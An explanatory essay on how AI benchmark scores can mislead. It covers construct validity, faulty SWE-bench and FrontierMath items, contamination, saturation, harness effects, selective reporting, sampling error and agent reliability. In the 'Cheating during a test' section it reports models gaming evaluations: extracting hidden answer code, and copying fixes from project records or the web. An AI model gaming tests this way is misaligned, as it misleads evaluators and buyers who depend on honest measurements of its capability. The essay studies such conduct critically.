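Researchers can also use data to check whether a benchmark's label is accurate. Two benchmarks that measure reasoning should rank models in a similar order (convergent validity), and a reasoning benchmark should agree less closely with one that measures something else (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for its main analysis.

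Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as closely as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. This doesn't prove that either kind of benchmark is invalid, because a strong general factor would produce the same pattern, and they did not control for one. Psychologists still treat people's mental abilities as distinct even though they correlate. For a buyer ranking models, though, a knowledge score adds little to a reasoning score.

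BBQ is meant to measure social bias, but its accuracy score correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average strength of correlation was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. A company could therefore appear to have made its model fairer when it had mainly improved its reasoning.

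The format of a test also affected the rankings. One multiple-choice benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests, and its rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of free-answer refusal tests. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, having the same format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as having the same label.

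Averaging scores from several benchmarks reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that we can tolerate flaws in individual mathematics benchmarks because we have many of them and their errors should average out. But a language-model grader that favours long answers, for example, will introduce the same error into every benchmark that uses it. A buyer who wants to combine several scores should therefore look for tests with different formats.

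### Why evaluators may need a theory of capability

Even a well-labelled benchmark doesn't establish how its questions relate to the underlying skills. Jo and Wilson compare several theories of this relation, and they want evaluators to state their theory of capability.

In one family of theories, a test-taker either has or lacks each skill that a question requires. A test-taker with the necessary skills answers correctly with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a slip. One without them answers correctly with probability *g*, the chance of a lucky guess. Suppose some questions draw on two skills, *s* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.2, and a model gets them right 20% of the time. If the questions require both skills, the model must lack at least one. If either skill is enough, because there are two ways to solve the problem, the model must lack both. A developer would therefore draw different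 conclusions about what to fix from the same answers, depending on how the skills combine.

Jo and Wilson found a similar effect in real data. They applied four theories to the answers of seven small open models on eight tasks, including recommending films, judging causes and recognising sarcasm. One theory treated skills as separate and could explain poor film recommendations only through low estimates of social reasoning. Another linked the skills in a network and added world knowledge. Because the models did comparatively well on sarcasm, this theory attributed more of their mistakes to missing knowledge and produced much higher estimates of social reasoning.

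The experiment does not show which estimate is right. Jo and Wilson chose the skills and the links between them as a demonstration. Simple averages and a method that adjusts for difficulty ranked the models in mostly the same order, so the choice of theory seems to matter more for diagnosing a model's weaknesses than for deciding which model is best.

To allow for the systematic effect of wording on a model's answers, Jo and Wilson add a term to the formula from classical test theory:

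φᵢ = θᵢ + *s*(*x*ᵢ) + εᵢ.

A model's observed score on a question combines its true score, the effect of the question's wording, and random error. A benchmark normally has only one wording of each question, and the same people write most of the questions. If their style lowers a model's accuracy by five points, adding a thousand questions in the same style will not correct the error. Rewording each question in several ways should help, although nobody knows the full range of wordings that users will choose.

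Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to publish an "Evaluation Card" that explains what a higher score means, which skills the tasks involve and which sources of variation the evaluator tested or held fixed. Where possible, evaluators should also check whether their conclusions hold under another theory. No single theory will suit everyone. As *The Benchmark Trap* points out, a software engineer may want to know how accurately a model does mathematics in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to know how closely its mathematical thinking resembles a person's.

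### The case for putting prediction first

Other researchers care less about theory and judge a benchmark by how well it predicts outcomes such as failures after deployment or user satisfaction. This is close to the criterion-based validation that psychologists were already using in the 1950s. It is also a sensible standard for the retailer, which doesn't particularly need a theory of reasoning and wants an agent that settles refunds correctly.

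Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make a related case for abandoning "intelligence" as the thing to measure. They would evaluate a model *M* by its expected performance over a range of tasks:

E_G(*M*) = 𝔼_{*t*∼*Q*}[*f*_M(*t*)].

Here *f*_M(*t*) is the model's performance on task *t*, and *Q* describes how likely each task is to come up. If 70% of the retailer's cases are simple ones that an agent gets right 95% of the time, and the other 30% are disputes that it gets right half the time, its expected performance is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 81.5%. We can calculate this without assuming a hidden quality called intelligence.

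But it does need *Q*, and the makers of a public benchmark have to decide which tasks belong in it. Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average is not enough, because two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on very hard tasks and the other fails on trivial ones. They propose measuring how success changes with difficulty, but this requires an account of what makes a task difficult, which is part of a theory of capability.

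Their evidence against intelligence tests is not very strong either. They show that models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles do not closely follow their scores on LMArena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. Popular answers are not always correct, so this comparison is weak evidence of which test better predicts useful work.

Relying on a benchmark without knowing why it predicts performance also becomes risky when conditions change. The retailer might find that a benchmark predicted how well last year's agents handled refunds. If a developer trains the next agent differently, the retailer will have no good reason to expect the benchmark to predict that agent's performance unless it knows why the earlier predictions held.

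Theory can also improve prediction. Kearns built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its capabilities, and those capabilities produce benchmark scores with some measurement error. Kearns's model predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than an approach that ignored measurement error. The work is a master's thesis based on one leaderboard, so the result needs repeating. The two standards can give different results, as Zhu found with economic benchmarks. Jo and Wilson reasonably want both. They accept that real outcomes should decide whether an evaluation succeeded, and they want a theory to clarify what the scores are predicting.

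### Tests designed for people

Developers often give models school exams, professional exams and personality tests. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

Their argument is that psychologists select and score test questions according to how a particular group of people answers them. For one personality test, that group is English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. A common statistical model of such a test is

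*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where *X*ᵢ is the answer to question *i*, ξ is the trait, αᵢ is a baseline for the question, λᵢ is how strongly the answer reflects the trait, and εᵢ is random variation. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. If α or λ differs between people and language models, the same score can mean different things for each.

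A model can score like a typical person on a personality test without responding to the content of any statement. Respondents rate statements from 1 to 5, and psychologists reverse the scoring for some of them, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" and disagreeing with "I am quiet" both count towards being outgoing. If half the statements are reversed and a model answers 4 to everything, it scores 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. That would look typical in one human sample, where the averages for different traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66.

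Exams have a related weakness because they leave out skills that every candidate is assumed to have, such as reading the date on a receipt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) uses the term "measurement phantoms" for regularities in a model's language that researchers mistake for psychological traits.

Freiesleben still thinks evaluators should start from theories of human ability. People will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend, so researchers should check whether the human pattern holds and revise the theory if it doesn't. He notes that some studies have found very high reasoning scores alongside very low working-memory scores, which we wouldn't expect from theories of human ability. He would suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature.

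These doubts affect claims about traits more than claims about tasks. If a model correctly answers a fresh set of tax questions, it can answer tax questions of that kind, whether or not it reasons as an accountant does. To support broader claims, researchers could calibrate tests on models themselves. This should be easier than testing people in one respect, because researchers can give the same model another hundred tests at little cost. New kinds of model could make the calibration out of date. But Desai and colleagues found that their main results held for models released both before and after October 2024, so some of these patterns may persist as new models replace old ones.

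## What distorts a benchmark score

A benchmark score can be too high or too low even when the tasks suit what the benchmark is meant to measure. Suppose the retailer is comparing two agents that scored 82% and 80% on the same 100 customer-service tasks. The answer key may be wrong for some tasks. One agent may have seen the tasks in training, or its developer may have run the test with more helpful software. The two-point lead may also be luck. A larger test would reduce the effect of luck but not fix the other errors.

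### Faulty items

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of programming ability, included some faulty tests. Its makers collected bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the changes programmers had made to fix the bugs. A model receives a report and the code as it stood before the fix, and passes if its own change satisfies a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

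OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems and found that 59.4% still had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that a correct fix did not need. One set of tests requires a function named "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check for fixes to two others.

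The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that were audited. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and unfair problems are especially likely to be selected this way. The 82 or so faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500. Nobody audited the other 362, but o3 solved them consistently, so few are likely to have tests that reject correct solutions. They could still have tests that accept wrong ones, which an audit of failures will miss.

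If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, a model without inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, after rising only six points in six months. Much of that slowdown may therefore have come from the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and counted 200 as broken (27.4% of the public set). Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to each task, and counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole public set is broken, although neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. It then withdrew its recommendation.

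Some of these faults raise scores. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents put the figure at 4.1%. Lenient tests may help explain how the best models scored 80.3% on a benchmark with about 30% of its tasks broken. If every broken task had been impossible, the highest possible score would have been about 70%.

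Epoch AI found even more errors in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count, after human review, was higher. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, or 42% of the original 350.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all models scored higher on the corrected version of the benchmark, but their rankings stayed similar. The faulty version was therefore almost as useful for choosing between models, but it considerably understated how much research mathematics AI could do.

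### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, tends to raise scores. SWE-bench is particularly exposed because its problems and solutions were on public websites before the benchmark existed.

One way to detect contamination is to get a model to reproduce what it saw in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns to find a prompt that drew out memorized material. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. All three models reproduced parts of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini produced details of the description and the exact code change.

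This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from this, because a model may be able to recite a solution it could also have worked out.

There is some evidence that exposure helped. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that introduced this setting. An experienced programmer might have remembered that too, so it is hard to tell a leaked answer from ordinary knowledge. Exposure was useful here because the problem was faulty. A model that has memorized the original fix can meet requirements that are missing from the description.

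Evaluators can reduce contamination by writing new items or keeping items private. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete solution word for word. Epoch has published only 12 FrontierMath problems and keeps the others private.

Keeping a benchmark private makes it harder to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks when organisations hide part of how they evaluate models. Expert mathematicians had vetted FrontierMath, yet 42% of its problems needed correction or removal, and outsiders could inspect very few of them. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) suggest keeping the questions secret but publishing the procedures for writing, checking and scoring them. This seems a sensible compromise, although outsiders still couldn't spot a wrong answer.

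Private test questions also become less secret with use, because evaluators usually have to send them to a company's servers to test its model. New questions are therefore better protected against leaking into training data than old private ones. The retailer has an advantage because its refund records from last month are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Saturation makes the gaps between scores uninformative, although it doesn't make any one score wrong.

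Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best models and divided it by the gap's standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance. If the result is *R*, their saturation index is

S = e^(−*R*²).

The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and close to 0 when the gap is clear. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks it was at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high.

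This count depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. They treat a benchmark with *n* items as if it had √*n*, to prevent a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 2,500 items and the fifth-best scores 90%. Treating these as 50 items gives a standard error of 5.7 points and an index of 0.88, which is high. Using all 2,500 gives a standard error of 0.8 points and an index of 0.002, which is very low.

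Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of this choice. The benchmarks' ranking changed little (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. Their work is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are most saturated than of how many are saturated.

Older benchmarks were more often saturated, with a share of 54.5% among those more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis of all the factors together. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

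Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so the comparison is weak. It also doesn't show that privacy fails to prevent contamination, because a benchmark with no leaked items will still become saturated if models get good enough at its tasks.

The index can also be high when all the leading models do badly. Five models that each score 40% would be just as hard to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. When scores are near the maximum and the test is valid, saturation may mean that the models have mastered the task. If every candidate scored 99% on a good test of refund calculations, the retailer could choose between them on other grounds, such as price.

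Evaluators who need to separate the best models have to write harder items. Esposito and Zhang express an item's power to discriminate between leading models as

*d* = φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*).

Here θ is the item's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the leading models, and *z* is how much the item has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ is highest when θ equals *c*, because an item that every model solves, or no model solves, doesn't distinguish between them. As models improve, useful items have to be harder, and fewer experts can write them. Esposito and Zhang expect the cost to rise faster and faster. Their evidence on experts' pay comes from micro1, a data vendor with an interest in this conclusion.

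### Harness and elicitation

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions. A model scores well by solving the games in few moves compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

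| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference between them. At maximum effort, switching harnesses changed the score by 36 points. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no extended reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

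OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how a harness can have such a large effect. OpenAI had noticed that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on these puzzles even though it could finish commercial video games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and had Sol summarise old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

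OpenAI benefits from this explanation, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support it. A harness can also inflate a score by doing part of the task. In another setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. ARC Prize cautioned that these results measured the model and its tools combined, since the human players had no such help.

The better harness depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A common harness gives a fairer comparison between models, although models that work well within its restrictions still have an advantage. To find the limit of a model's capability, the evaluator should use the features the developer built for that model. The retailer should test each agent with the software it would run in practice.

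Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, Standard. The fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result with clear labels.

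### Cheating during a test

A model can also raise its score by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR found cheating when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

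The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This may underestimate Sol's capability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Undetected cheating would count as success under all three rules, so even the lowest figure could be too high.

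Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, but those scores came from OpenAI.

Some models have also found answers to SWE-bench Pro while taking the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after discovering that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. This differs from contamination, in which a model has already seen the answers in training.

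Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Claude Opus 4.8 reportedly retrieved the fix from project records or the web in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these figures are right, retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking them lowered the score by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of those problems without copying.

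Evaluators can detect cheating by reading transcripts and can prevent much of it by blocking access to the answers. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often cheating happens. A developer should therefore publish the rate of cheating with the score and say how it treated those attempts. The retailer would also want to know the rate because an agent that cheats on a test might break the shop's rules too.

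### Selective reporting

Even if every test is fair, a developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated this on Chatbot Arena, where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B is

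P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B).

Here β is a model's underlying strength, and σ is the same function the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. The method assumes that each score comes from an unbiased sample of contests. Choosing the best score from several versions breaks that assumption, because the highest score is likely to reflect luck as well as strength.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 11 points, we would expect the highest score to be about 22 points above that version's true strength through luck alone.

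The team also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck could easily produce a gap of this size and move a model several places. The evidence for larger gains is less clear because the paper describes its simulation inconsistently. In one passage, testing ten versions adds about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50.

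Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that all developers may test several versions and that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes after release. The Decoder reports that Arena also disputed that testing several versions automatically gives an advantage. The programmer Simon Willison thought an earlier reply from Arena had missed the main point, because developers could still choose a winner and keep the other scores secret.

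Arena is right that new votes reduce the effect of luck. If the site pooled 2,000 votes from before release with 8,000 later ones, only about a fifth of a gain from early luck would remain. But new votes can't remove an advantage that comes from fitting a model to Arena's users. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received 20.4% and 19.2% of the site's data. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks Arena results rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Some of the team work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They disclose this and say their own experience with the site prompted the study.

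There is also evidence against widespread gaming of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers report and benchmarks that they don't, then compared the results. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers had optimised for the reported benchmarks or published results selectively. The test was fairly coarse, because it counted a benchmark as a target if any leading developer had ever reported a score on it. The result makes large, widespread inflation of scores less likely, but it doesn't rule out that a developer made a flattering choice in a particular case.

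### Sampling error

If a model succeeds on a proportion *p* of *n* items, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The standard error is roughly how much the score would vary if the evaluator kept drawing new sets of similar items. For the retailer's second agent, which scored 80% on 100 tasks, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 72% to 88%.

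The first agent's two-point lead therefore means little. If the agents had taken separate tests of 100 tasks each, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 5.5 points. The 95% interval for the lead would run from about −9 to 13 points. With separate tests, distinguishing a two-point lead from chance would take about 3,000 tasks per agent.

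Giving both agents the same tasks allows a more precise comparison, because tasks that both solve or both fail have no effect on the difference. If *b* is the number of tasks that only the first agent solves and *c* the number that only the second solves, the lead is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

Suppose the retailer has 1,000 tasks, and the first agent solves 30 that the second fails, while the second solves 10 that the first fails. The lead is still two points, but its 95% interval is now 0.8 to 3.2, so the first agent is probably better. If the retailer ignored the pairing, the interval would be −1.4 to 5.4. Pairing helps most when the agents fail on similar tasks. If those counts had been 110 and 90 instead of 30 and 10, the interval would again include zero.

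Even with pairing, a test can be too small to show which agent is better. With 100 tasks, the same pattern of results would be three tasks that only the first agent solved and one that only the second solved. Four coin tosses split at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time.

These formulas assume that items are independent, but they often aren't. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from at most 12 projects, and a model that has learned one project's code well will tend to do well on all its problems. If items come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Suppose the retailer's 100 tasks came from 20 customers with five requests each, and ρ was 0.5. The factor would be 3, so the test would be as informative as 33 independent tasks, and the interval around 80% would widen to about 66% to 94%.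 Evaluators can account for this correlation by calculating the error from differences between groups.

Sampling error is as likely to raise a single model's score as to lower it, but it is more likely to have raised the top score on a leaderboard, because luck helped decide which model came first. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates the size of this "winner's curse". The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of the current leaders' scores. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

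A benchmark score can be biased even when its interval is narrow. *SOTA or Luck?* acknowledges that its corrections cover only the sampling of tasks, and that contamination and selective reporting can add further bias. The formulas here also leave out variation between repeated runs on the same task.

### When developers test their own models

A company that tests its own model often chooses the harness, the reasoning effort, how to treat cheating and which results to publish. Each choice may be reasonable, but a company that makes these choices after seeing the scores can easily favour its own product.

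TNW reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score for Claude Fable 5.1, a rival model from Anthropic, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Two Anthropic scores on a medical benchmark rose, so not every change favoured OpenAI. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the software and the run. That is true in general, but a change of nearly ten points needs a fuller explanation. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI says that scores often shift in the hours before a launch, and suggests that companies should explain any change to a published figure.

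Developers sometimes publish results that don't suit them. For instance, OpenAI withdrew its own recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. A conflict of interest is a reason for an outsider to repeat a test, as ARC Prize did with the harness, but it doesn't prove the developer's result is wrong.

Outside evaluators often depend on developers too. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. But it also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

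Esposito and Zhang argue that the market will not solve this problem, because a private company receives only part of the value its benchmark has for society and so will spend too little on keeping it valid. They propose protected collections of test items under independent control, funded wholly or partly by the public. The developer would then no longer control the test, but evaluators would still need the developer's permission to examine a model before its release.

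## Reliability: succeeding every time rather than on average

Suppose an independent evaluator has dealt with all these problems and finds that an agent settles 70% of the retailer's test requests correctly. The retailer still doesn't know whether the agent would settle the same request correctly tomorrow, which requests it will get wrong, or how much damage its mistakes will do.

### Two agents with the same average

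Two agents can both average 70% on a test but differ in reliability. Agent A might always solve the same 70% of tasks and always fail the others, while Agent B has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. A single run of the test cannot distinguish them, yet many papers report an average from a single run, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out.

Running each task several times separates the two agents. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If *p* is the chance of success on a task and E is the average over all tasks,

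pass^k = E[*p*ᵏ] and pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − *p*)ᵏ].

For agent A, *p* is 1 on 70% of tasks and 0 on the rest, so raising it to a power does not change it. For agent B, pass^5 is 0.7⁵ = 0.17 and pass@5 is 1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.998.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass^5 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| pass@5 | 0.70 | 0.998 |

Evaluators have to estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. *τ-bench*, which introduced pass^k, estimates it as the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. If an agent solves a task in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 0.6.

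Which agent is better depends on whether anyone can check the results. Researchers first used pass@k for programming, where automatic tests can pick out a correct attempt. If a program could recognise a correct refund decision before any money moved, the retailer could let agent B try five times and would almost always get a correct decision. Agent A would gain nothing from extra attempts. But a customer normally gets one answer, and without a checker agent B will get 30% of its cases wrong.

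The retailer could run each kind of request several times and might find that agent A always handles unworn clothes correctly and always fails when a customer has paid partly with a gift card. It could then leave the unworn clothes to A and send the gift-card requests to a clerk, provided staff or software can recognise the difficult requests in advance. Agent B fails on 30% of every kind of request, so dividing the work this way would not help, and a clerk would have to check everything B did. Trial runs can also make B look more reliable than it is. If each task is run five times, B will solve about 17% of the tasks every time by luck, but it will still fail those same tasks 30% of the time in later runs.

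Real agents fall between the two. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o solved 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one attempt and 25% on all eight. (The paper labels the second figure pass@8, but pass@8 cannot be lower than the result for one attempt.) An agent like A would have stayed at 61%, and an agent like B would have dropped to 0.61⁸, or about 2%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends comparing pass^k with the average success rate raised to the power *k*. A much higher pass^k indicates that the outcomes of repeated attempts are correlated, for example because a task is easy or impossible for the agent.

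METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar mixture for GPT-5, a newer model than GPT-4o. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the software tasks near the limit of its ability, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. An organisation that sorts its tasks this way can also see what an update does. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a paired test to compare the number of tasks an agent solves every time only after a change with the number it solved every time only before. The average success rate could stay the same even if many tasks moved in each direction.

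### How errors compound over many steps

Long tasks make small error rates matter more. If a task has *N* necessary steps and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it gets them all right is *p*ᴺ. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step will complete a 10-step refund without a mistake 90% of the time, and a 69-step task just under half the time.

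The same formula gives the longest task that an agent can complete with a chosen success rate *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the length of task it can finish half the time grows tenfold, from about 69 steps to about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that improvements too small to notice on short tests can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

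Agents can notice and correct their mistakes, but the multiplication treats every mistake as final. If an agent errs on 1% of steps and corrects nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. Its chance of success then falls to one half after about 693 steps, the same as for an agent that errs on 0.1% of steps and corrects none of its errors.

However, the evidence suggests that agents recover from few of their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks of conversations involving software tools. A judge model found errors in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on the other. The paper reports that the agent later recovered from only 19% of its faulty steps. In the example with 99% accuracy per step, that rate of recovery would extend the 69 steps to 85. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 2,518 runs in which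 agents rarely caught their own errors. It also warns that the first mistake may not cause the failure to recover, since a hard task could cause both.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that models do not reliably improve their answers by reconsidering them without outside feedback, and sometimes replace correct answers with wrong ones. An error message from the shop's database gives an agent more information than rereading its own work does.

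Multiplication also assumes that mistakes are independent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which models received the plan and all the knowledge they needed, and only had to carry out the steps. When models answered without extended reasoning, earlier errors made later ones more likely, which makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts. With extended reasoning, Qwen3's accuracy stayed fairly stable over 100 turns.

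Dependence between errors can also make long tasks easier than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, only about 35% of runs will be error-free. But if the errors all occur in the same runs, perhaps because the agent sometimes misreads the policy at the start and gets everything wrong afterwards, 90% of runs will be error-free.

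Developers can build error correction into the system. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) broke a task into the smallest possible steps and corrected errors along the way. Suppose three copies of a model attempt each step and the majority answer is used. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% of steps, and the chance of finishing without an error stays above one half for roughly 2,300 steps. But copies of the same model often make the same mistake, and voting would not help with the tasks that agent A always fails. The paper also assumes that someone has defined the steps, which is harder for a disputed refund than for a puzzle with fixed rules.

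### Four dimensions of reliability

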